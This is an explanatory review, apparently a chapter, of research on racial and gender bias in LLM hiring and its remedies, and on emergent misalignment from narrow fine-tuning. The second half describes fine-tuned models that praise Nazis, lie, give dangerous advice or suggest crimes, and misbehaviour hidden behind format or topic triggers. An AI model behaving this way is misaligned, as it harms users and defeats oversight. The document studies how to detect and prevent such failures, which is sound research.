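Bias in hiring is harder to detect than a failure to refuse a harmful request, which a reader can see in a single answer. A single rejected job application is no evidence of bias, because there may have been good reasons to reject the candidate. Researchers therefore give the model matched CVs, which differ only in the details that signal race or gender, and compare how often it recommends an interview. Economists have long tested human employers in the same way.

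### Fair in simple tests, biased in realistic ones

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used names and pronouns to mark the candidates in 111 real CVs of IT workers as Black or White and as male or female. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair hiring.

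With a simple prompt, every model's racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was at most 2 percentage points. Earlier studies had found similar results and concluded that an instruction was enough. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose to between 6.6 and 8.9 points for the commercial models and to 11.6 for the open model Mistral Small 24B. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men.

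The instructions did not prevent this bias. Even with one that explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups, the commercial models had racial gaps of 7 to 11 points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed most of the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed, so an employer reading it would not have noticed the bias.

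The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, while the bias in later generations was in the opposite direction. Training that pushes a model towards one group could therefore correct the bias in one generation and worsen it in the next.

### Moving every candidate to the same point

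Karvonen and Marks's edit removes the difference between groups, whichever group the model favours. They computed the race and gender directions from an older synthetic dataset of paragraph-long scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, which contained none of the CVs or company details. At each layer they averaged the activations over all tokens, separately for the two groups, to get r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry of the result by the standard deviation of that entry, and scaled the vector to length 1. If u is this direction, the midpoint between the two groups is

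b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

and the edit changes each activation vector v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the average reading along the race direction is 5 for one group and 3 for the other, b is the midpoint, 4, and the edit sets every reading to 4. Ablation would set every reading to 0. In early trials, ablation worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The final edit corrects race and gender together, at every layer and token. If the two directions overlap, each reading ends up slightly off its midpoint. Unlike steering, the edit has no strength to tune, so there was less opportunity to fit it to the test.

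The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from the study's published results. Gaps are in percentage points, with positive values favouring Black candidates and negative values favouring White candidates. MMLU is the general-knowledge test that Chen and colleagues also used.

| Model | Gap, Meta prompt: before → after | Gap, college test: before → after | Candidates accepted, Meta prompt: before → after | Change in MMLU |
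|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |

The directions carried over from short invented scenarios to real CVs. The college test was harder because the CVs were anonymous, and the only hint of race was membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). These colleges may differ in more than race, but an edit built from different racial cues removed most of the gap, which suggests that race was the main cause. With General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, the edit also reduced gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1.

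Averaging across instructions makes the results look slightly better than they are, because gaps that favour different groups under different instructions can cancel out. Karvonen and Marks's claim that the remaining bias was always below 2.5% is true only of the averages. With single instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still had a racial gap of 4.5 points in one college test and a gender gap of 5.4 points in one Meta test. Some of this is probably noise, since each figure comes from at most about 220 pairs.

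A more serious side effect is that the edit changed how many candidates the models accepted. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to correcting bias, but in Gemma-3 12B, raising the acceptance rate for White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would have increased overall acceptance by only about 5 points. It rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also seems to have lowered the model's threshold for accepting candidates. With the top-10% rule, the same model accepted 59% of candidates before the edit and 74% after it. In Mistral, the acceptance rate for Black candidates instead fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates hardly changed. With the simple prompt, the edit changed acceptance by less than 2 points in every model, so testing that prompt alone would have missed the problem.

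Karvonen and Marks compared the edit only with anti-bias instructions, not with fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that targeted training might also reduce the bias. They tested only the two attributes that the edit was built to neutralise. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 decisions in ten fields and found that changing a person's name or race altered 2.2% of decisions on average, while changing credentials or prestige altered 5.8%. There is no clear reason to expect that neutralising a race direction would stop a model from giving undue weight to a famous employer.

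### A race edit that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar idea. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented applicants for university places and jobs, with names that suggested the applicant's race. They trained a projection to find a "race subspace" (several directions rather than one), so that swapping this part of the activations between two applicants would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

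The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's decisions across four races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. In Gemma, the edit reduced bias in admissions from 13.5 to 5.8. Removing the admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7, but removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it to 4.0. Much of the improvement in hiring may therefore have had little to do with race. Given the same admissions details as a bulleted list, the edited model accepted only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. Its bias score improved, but only because it rejected almost everyone. The transfer was even weaker in Llama.

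Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a separate dataset partly because of these results. The two edits differ in several ways that could explain the different outcomes. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, at one layer and only at the last token, just before the model gives its decision. A subspace that large may include much that is specific to the task and the prompt's layout. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute throughout the network, in much larger models. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which ones matter.

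### When a feature's label is misleading

Both of these edits started from examples that differed in race. With a sparse autoencoder, a developer can instead choose a feature by its label, which is convenient but risky. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20. None of the features did much harm to the model's general knowledge between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

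The researchers measured bias within the safe range using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, even though the label suggests it would reduce bias. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature was not especially active on text about age. Similarly, a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

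The labels describe the passages that activate a feature. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias may make the model more likely to talk about gender, including in answers that BBQ counts as biased. Overlap between directions could account for some of the other effects, as in the earlier toy model, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of them.

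Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the two features from 29 candidates using the same BBQ scores they reported, and they sampled only ten answers per question. In a small experiment on political questions, ordinary prompting worked about as well as steering and had similar side effects.

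### Data that cannot separate two explanations

Suppose every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier can label every example correctly using only gender, and more examples of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of the small model Pythia-70M, then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

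Their remedy, SHIFT, uses features to change what the classifier relies on. They estimated how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's output and found 67 features with a sizeable effect. After reading the text that activated each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated words. They ablated these 55 and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same confounded data.

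In the table, a gender match of 50% means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession for which the classifier is least accurate.

| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to similarities with chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
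| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. For the worst group, the team's own judgement worked better than an automatic choice based on the balanced data. Not needing balanced labels is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when a developer cannot collect examples that separate the two explanations. When such examples exist, training on them is simpler and works at least as well.

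However, the experiment was easier than most real cases. The team had created the confound, so they knew that gender was the problem, although the method does not require that knowledge. Single words in a biography, such as "she", also reveal gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, since features that detect certain words may be enough. A model that infers race from a college and an address might not have such a word-level feature to remove.

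### Fine-tuning towards balance

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to reduce gender bias and then tested the models on new tasks. Their training questions were about money, such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They define a model as fair if it gives both answers the same probability.

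Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), adjusts all the weights to minimise

L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. L_gap is the average squared difference between the two probabilities, L_norm is a KL divergence that limits changes on neutral prompts, and the λs are weights. L_gap is needed because the first two terms alone don't stop the shift when the probabilities become equal. Without it, two of the three models swung to the opposite stereotype.

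The stereotype gap in the table is the difference, from 0 to 1, between the probabilities of the two answers on held-out questions of the same kind. To measure the income gap, the team later trained the models to predict from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women the model classifies as high earners.

| Model | Stereotype gap: original | DPO | Without gap term | FACU | Income gap: original | FACU |
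|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.390 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.614 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.984 | 0.029 | 0.342 | 0.331 |

FACU nearly eliminated the stereotype gap, and Arzaghi and colleagues report that it also reduced gender bias on two benchmarks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. Both cover other subjects and use names and pronouns absent from the training. This fits the ten-failure study, where the social-bias repair also helped with a new format. The effect on decisions was much smaller. When the team trained the models to predict income, employment and credit risk, 23 of 27 fairness measures improved, but the income gap shrank by only about a point. For Llama, the gap on the credit task rose from 0.050 to 0.118, although that dataset is small.

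DPO achieved little here. The settings may have been too gentle, since training hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. Stronger settings could easily have overshot equality, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. *BiasGRPO* (2026) also found DPO weak against bias. DPO raised accuracy on BBQ's gender questions from 41.0% to only 41.4%, while a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another reached 44.5%.

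Karvonen and Marks's edit had a much larger effect on decisions than FACU, but FACU was tested under harder conditions. After FACU, the models were trained further on data with gender disparities, which could have reintroduced some of the bias. Even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap if more men than women in the data really were high earners, whereas with matched CVs, any consistent gap is due to the details the researchers changed. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and the same CVs, which nobody seems to have done.

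### When the task needs the concept

Ignoring race and gender is reasonable when a model compares two otherwise identical CVs. It would be a serious mistake for a medical assistant deciding which patients need cervical screening, or a legal assistant reviewing a complaint of sex discrimination, because they can treat people fairly only by taking these differences into account.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested models on questions of this kind, where the right answer depends on recognising a real difference between groups. Models that did very well on standard fairness benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 out of 1. More capable models were better at telling when a difference mattered, but no better at recognising the difference itself. Existing debiasing methods lowered the scores, and some models abandoned factual answers they had previously got right. The same changes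 in their answers would have raised their scores on a benchmark that rewards equal treatment in every question.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions whether poor scores prove that models can't recognise relevant differences between groups. The answer affects which repair to choose. If a model knows about a relevant difference but has learned to treat all groups identically, it may only need better training examples, and an edit that removes the concept would make the problem worse.

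Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing all knowledge of them. But their edit acts on every token, so it would also affect decisions about CVs in which gender is relevant, such as that of a candidate who ran a women's health clinic. MMLU is a poor test for this damage because few of its questions depend on a particular person's race or gender. The FACU loss has a similar weakness, since it would push a model towards equal probabilities even for questions whose true answers differ between men and women. The developer has to keep such questions out of the training data.

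Because the hiring edit runs as extra code, an employer could switch it on for CV screening and leave it off for everything else, a practical advantage over changing the weights permanently. Within a single task, a classifier could control when the edit applies, as in ToxEdit for harmful prompts. But the classifier would have to detect when race or gender is relevant, a judgement that the models in the difference-awareness tests often got wrong.

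## Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can create faults as well as correct them, sometimes in areas that seem unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security weakness. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

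The training loss does not reveal the problem, because a model that has become generally malicious can reproduce the insecure code as well as one that has only become a careless programmer.

### Insecure code, bad advice and the controls

Betley's team trained two control models to find out what in the data caused the misbehaviour. They trained one to answer the same requests with secure code. They trained the other on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second result suggests that insecure code is not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. An assistant that supplies weak code on request may mean well, while one that inserts it unasked probably does not, and this difference seems to affect what the model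 learns. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

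*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent. Before any fine-tuning, the share was 0.08%.

| Subject of the training data | After training on bad answers | After training on good answers |
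|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.3% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 0.1% |

Narrow fine-tuning may cause broad misbehaviour by making a model forget its safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so forgetting cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, at least when models are trained by imitation.

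Another explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that a model needs smaller changes to its weights to become generally misaligned than to misbehave in only one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong cases in which a model fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards, so the weakness seems to be partly present before fine-tuning.

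### A persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal change behind the misalignment. The autoencoder splits the activations at GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They steered the original model along each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

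The strongest of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. It also responds to jailbreaks that have the model play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

These features suggest how narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and some of them are more likely than others to give wrong advice. Strengthening an unpleasant character therefore lowers the loss on bad advice, but the model also takes on that character's opinions about crime and power. Wang and colleagues found some direct support for this in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, its reasoning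 sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Adding the toxic persona vector made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this steering almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal information. Different features also control different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Correcting a single feature may therefore leave some of the misbehaviour in place.

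The feature may be more useful as a warning. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, it was already clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions. A developer monitoring it would have had reason to look for a failure the tests had missed. The feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but the team had chosen it partly because its activity rose in those same misaligned models.

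Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had questions that reliably produced it. They therefore repeated the first step of the search using the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most, so someone reading the list might have become suspicious. Confirming that a feature causes misbehaviour still requires knowing what to measure, and the team did not solve that problem for unknown failures.

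### Repair with good data, and what it leaves behind

Wang and colleagues easily repaired the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it again on good answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, which shows that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can generalise between largely unrelated subjects.

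The repair was less complete on a broader set of misbehaviours. All of them became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health data seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without removing much of the underlying habit of writing insecure code.

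Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, the model looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual test questions. But when a system message told it to put its answers inside a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, the share of misaligned answers to the same questions rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

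A rate of 0.41% is low, so training on good data afterwards removed most of the problem. Mixing good and bad data from the start was much less effective. When 90% of the data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25.0% of the time with the Python format. GPT-4.1 gave them at most 2.1% of the time in the standard test, but 43.3% of the time with the Python format. Even when only 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python format, and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time.

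Wang and colleagues had also mixed good and bad data, and found that mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code examples were insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. Dubiński's results show that these figures only indicate when misalignment becomes visible in answers to ordinary questions, so they don't establish a safe limit for contamination.

The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The training did not change its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

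These experiments also complicate the result of the classroom control. A GPT-4.1 model trained on "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions resembled its training prompts. GPT-4o trained on the same data did so 0.3% of the time, and the rate for models trained on secure code was near zero.

Researchers usually test generalisation on topics and formats that differ from the training data. After a repair of this kind, they also need to ask unrelated questions in the style of the bad data. This is straightforward when the developer knows which data was bad. If a few hundred bad examples slipped unnoticed into a large dataset, nobody would know which format or topic to try.

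### Blocking concepts during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is designed to prevent the broad misbehaviour without changing the training data. The forum post *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

The researchers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way to see what changes. They then look for directions with either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the directions along which the activations changed most. For this step they use only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, not the questions that reveal the misalignment.

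Next, a person reads the passages with the highest and lowest values along each direction and decides which directions represent concepts the task should not need. For insecure code, these included some that responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

The researchers then go back to the original model and fine-tune it again with the chosen directions ablated. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions, each activation vector h becomes

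h′ = h − U(Uᵀh)

This is the earlier ablation formula applied to several directions at once. It also changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts earlier layers. A gradient g that passes back through the ablation becomes g − U(Uᵀg), which has no component along the blocked directions. Making earlier layers write more of the unwanted concepts at that point therefore doesn't reduce the training loss. After training, the researchers remove the ablation and run the model normally.

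CAFT with PCA directions reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B. SAE directions reduced it less. Both models could still write insecure code. To check that CAFT did not simply make the models learn less, the team compared it with ordinary training on fewer examples. At the same level of insecure coding, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Choosing the directions by hand also helped, since ablating random directions, or just the largest ones, reduced misalignment less.

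The team also tried tasks with a spurious cue, a pattern that gives the right answer throughout the training data but is not what the task is about. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in the training sentences always matched the stereotype for a profession. Other tasks presented two multiple-choice questions at once, and the model had to learn which one to answer. The researchers reversed the cue in the tests, so a model that relied on it would get nearly everything wrong. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE directions worked better than PCA on these tasks. CAFT extends the approach of SHIFT, which removed gender features from a biography classifier, to fine-tuning a whole language model.

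CAFT failed on a task where the model had to tell questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, and the team could not find separate features for these closely related ideas. Interpreting the directions also takes a lot of work, and automated descriptions were less reliable than human ones. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues think that examples of good behaviour would probably work better, and they recommend CAFT when no such examples are available. They knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect when they chose the directions, so their results do not show how well a person would choose directions for a failure that nobody had yet seen.

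CAFT has two deeper limits. The model may find a way to represent the blocked concept outside the blocked subspace. Even a perfect block rules out only one bad way of generalising, so the model may learn another that the researchers did not anticipate.

### When training finds a way round

A related method gives some evidence about leaks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features during training instead of ablating them. They identify 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that can both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then minimise

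L = L_task + λ · E[ Σ_(k in K⁺) max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_(k in K⁻) max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

where L_task is the ordinary loss, z_k is the strength of feature k in the model being trained, z_k⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original, and E is the average over the tokens of the answers. The set K⁺ contains features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves past its original value in the bad direction, and λ sets how much this costs.

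One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. The trade-off was better when Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. The features found with financial advice also worked for six other kinds of bad data, where a moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. This is good evidence that different kinds of bad data act through some of the same features.

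When training continued for more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this, so changes to those layers cannot fully explain it. Copying the original model's activations into the penalised layer made the misalignment disappear again, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer in some form. A new search found more features at the same layer that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate lower. Training seems to have moved the same behaviour to features that the original list did not cover.

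CAFT uses an ablation instead of a penalty, so it might work better or worse than the penalty over long training. But both methods depend on a fixed list of directions from one earlier fine-tuning run, and more training gives the model more opportunity to use directions that aren't on the list.

### Steering towards a trait in order to prevent it

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a seemingly opposite remedy, which adds an unwanted concept during training instead of removing it.

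Their method begins with a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, the researchers ask the model a set of questions twice, once with a system message that asks for the trait and once with one that asks for helpful behaviour. They keep the questions where both messages had the intended effect and average the activations over each answer. The persona vector is the difference

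e = (1/N) Σ h₊(q_i) − (1/N) Σ h₋(q_i)

where h₊(q_i) and h₋(q_i) are the average activations for question i with and without the trait, and N is the number of questions. A developer can subtract e while the finished model runs, which is ordinary steering. In preventative steering, the developer adds αe to the activations during fine-tuning and then removes it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the added vector means the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the bad data fits best when the reading along the trait's direction is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce a reading of 3. If extra code adds 3 during training, the data already fits, so the weights don't need to change the reading. When the code is removed after training, the reading returns to 0. Adding 5 would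 make training push the weights towards a reading of −2, and the finished model would show less of the trait than it did at the start.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared preventative steering with steering after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts, which also made it more likely to make things up. They then increased the strength of each kind of steering until the model made things up only as often as it had originally.

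| Qwen2.5-7B | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | – |
| Steering after training | 37% | Much worse |
| Preventative steering | 79% | Largely unchanged |

This comparison is fairer than most because both methods had to achieve the same reduction. Steering after training has to counteract a change already in the weights, and it affects every answer, including the correct ones. Preventative steering still lowered the model's score on the new facts by 14 points. In another test, with harmless medical data, it reduced sycophancy and invention from their original levels to about zero and barely changed the model's MMLU score. The overshoot in the toy example would suggest such a reduction.

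Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether three models refused dangerous requests, which MMLU does not measure. Fine-tuning on invented answers had left the models very willing to help with harmful requests. Preventative steering against invention reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Invention scores fell much less, to 77% and 95%.

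That side effect was welcome, but the side effects for sycophancy were mixed. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often (11.9% instead of 8.2%), but the model complied with fewer unsafe requests in another test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on that other test rose from 42% to 59%, while HarmBench results did not change. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any of these experiments and did not reveal the changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why so much fabrication remained.

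Preventative steering adds a concept and CAFT removes it, yet both prevent a model from learning it. The CAFT researchers later tested whether their ablation works partly by shifting the activations, as steering does. When they kept the shift but let the gradient through, one model did almost as well as with full CAFT, while the other became as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking only the gradient recovered most of the benefit in the second model. CAFT therefore sometimes acts like preventative steering and sometimes works differently, and the researchers don't know what determines which.

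### Several remedies on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other remedies in the same Qwen2.5-7B experiments that produced the rates for bad and good answers. One was a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Others mixed in harmless conversations, chosen either at random or selectively, amounting to 5% of the training data.

The selection looks for answers that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. For each example, the team computed

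s = (L_mis − L_ok) / (L_ok + ε)

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, L_ok is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the models less coherent, so the team filtered them out. The misaligned models used for scoring had never seen the bad data under test, so the selection had to work on an unfamiliar subject.

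The table gives averages over the four subjects, calculated from the study's results. The last column shows how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained to give, which Kaczér and colleagues use to measure whether it could still learn a narrow task.

| Remedy during training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
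| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Random good data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, was much weaker here, with 11.5% of general answers still misaligned.

Kaczér and colleagues consider selected good data the best remedy overall. It prevented broad misalignment about as well as preventative steering, as far as single runs can show, and left the narrow skill intact. But few developers want a model that gives bad legal advice, so most would prefer the lower figures in the last column. Preventative steering also kept the answers more coherent, and it did not stop the model from learning useful things by imitation. After training on questions in Faroese, the model answered 48.8% correctly with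 preventative steering, 41.6% with no remedy and 40.3% with selected good data.

The case for good data is stronger in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on school arithmetic raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%, probably because the model has to learn from its own answers and the vector makes them worse. Adding random good data did no harm. The KL penalty lowered arithmetic accuracy by only 3 points, but it completely prevented the model from learning a kind of algebra in which familiar symbols had new meanings, because it penalises useful changes as well as unwanted ones.

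Ustaomeroglu and Qu made a similar comparison and got a better trade-off from their feature penalty than from preventative steering, steering after training, a KL penalty or inoculation prompting. They did not test good data, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test a feature penalty, so the two leading remedies have not been compared on the same model and data. Neither study tested CAFT.

Mixing in good data may also confine the misbehaviour to prompts that resemble the bad examples, a risk that Dubiński and colleagues identified. Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats, but their main results combine the formats, which could hide one that still triggers misaligned answers. Preventative steering and feature penalties also need testing on prompts that resemble the bad examples, because both studies judged them mainly by general questions of the kind that Dubiński's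 models passed.

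## Cheating on graded tasks

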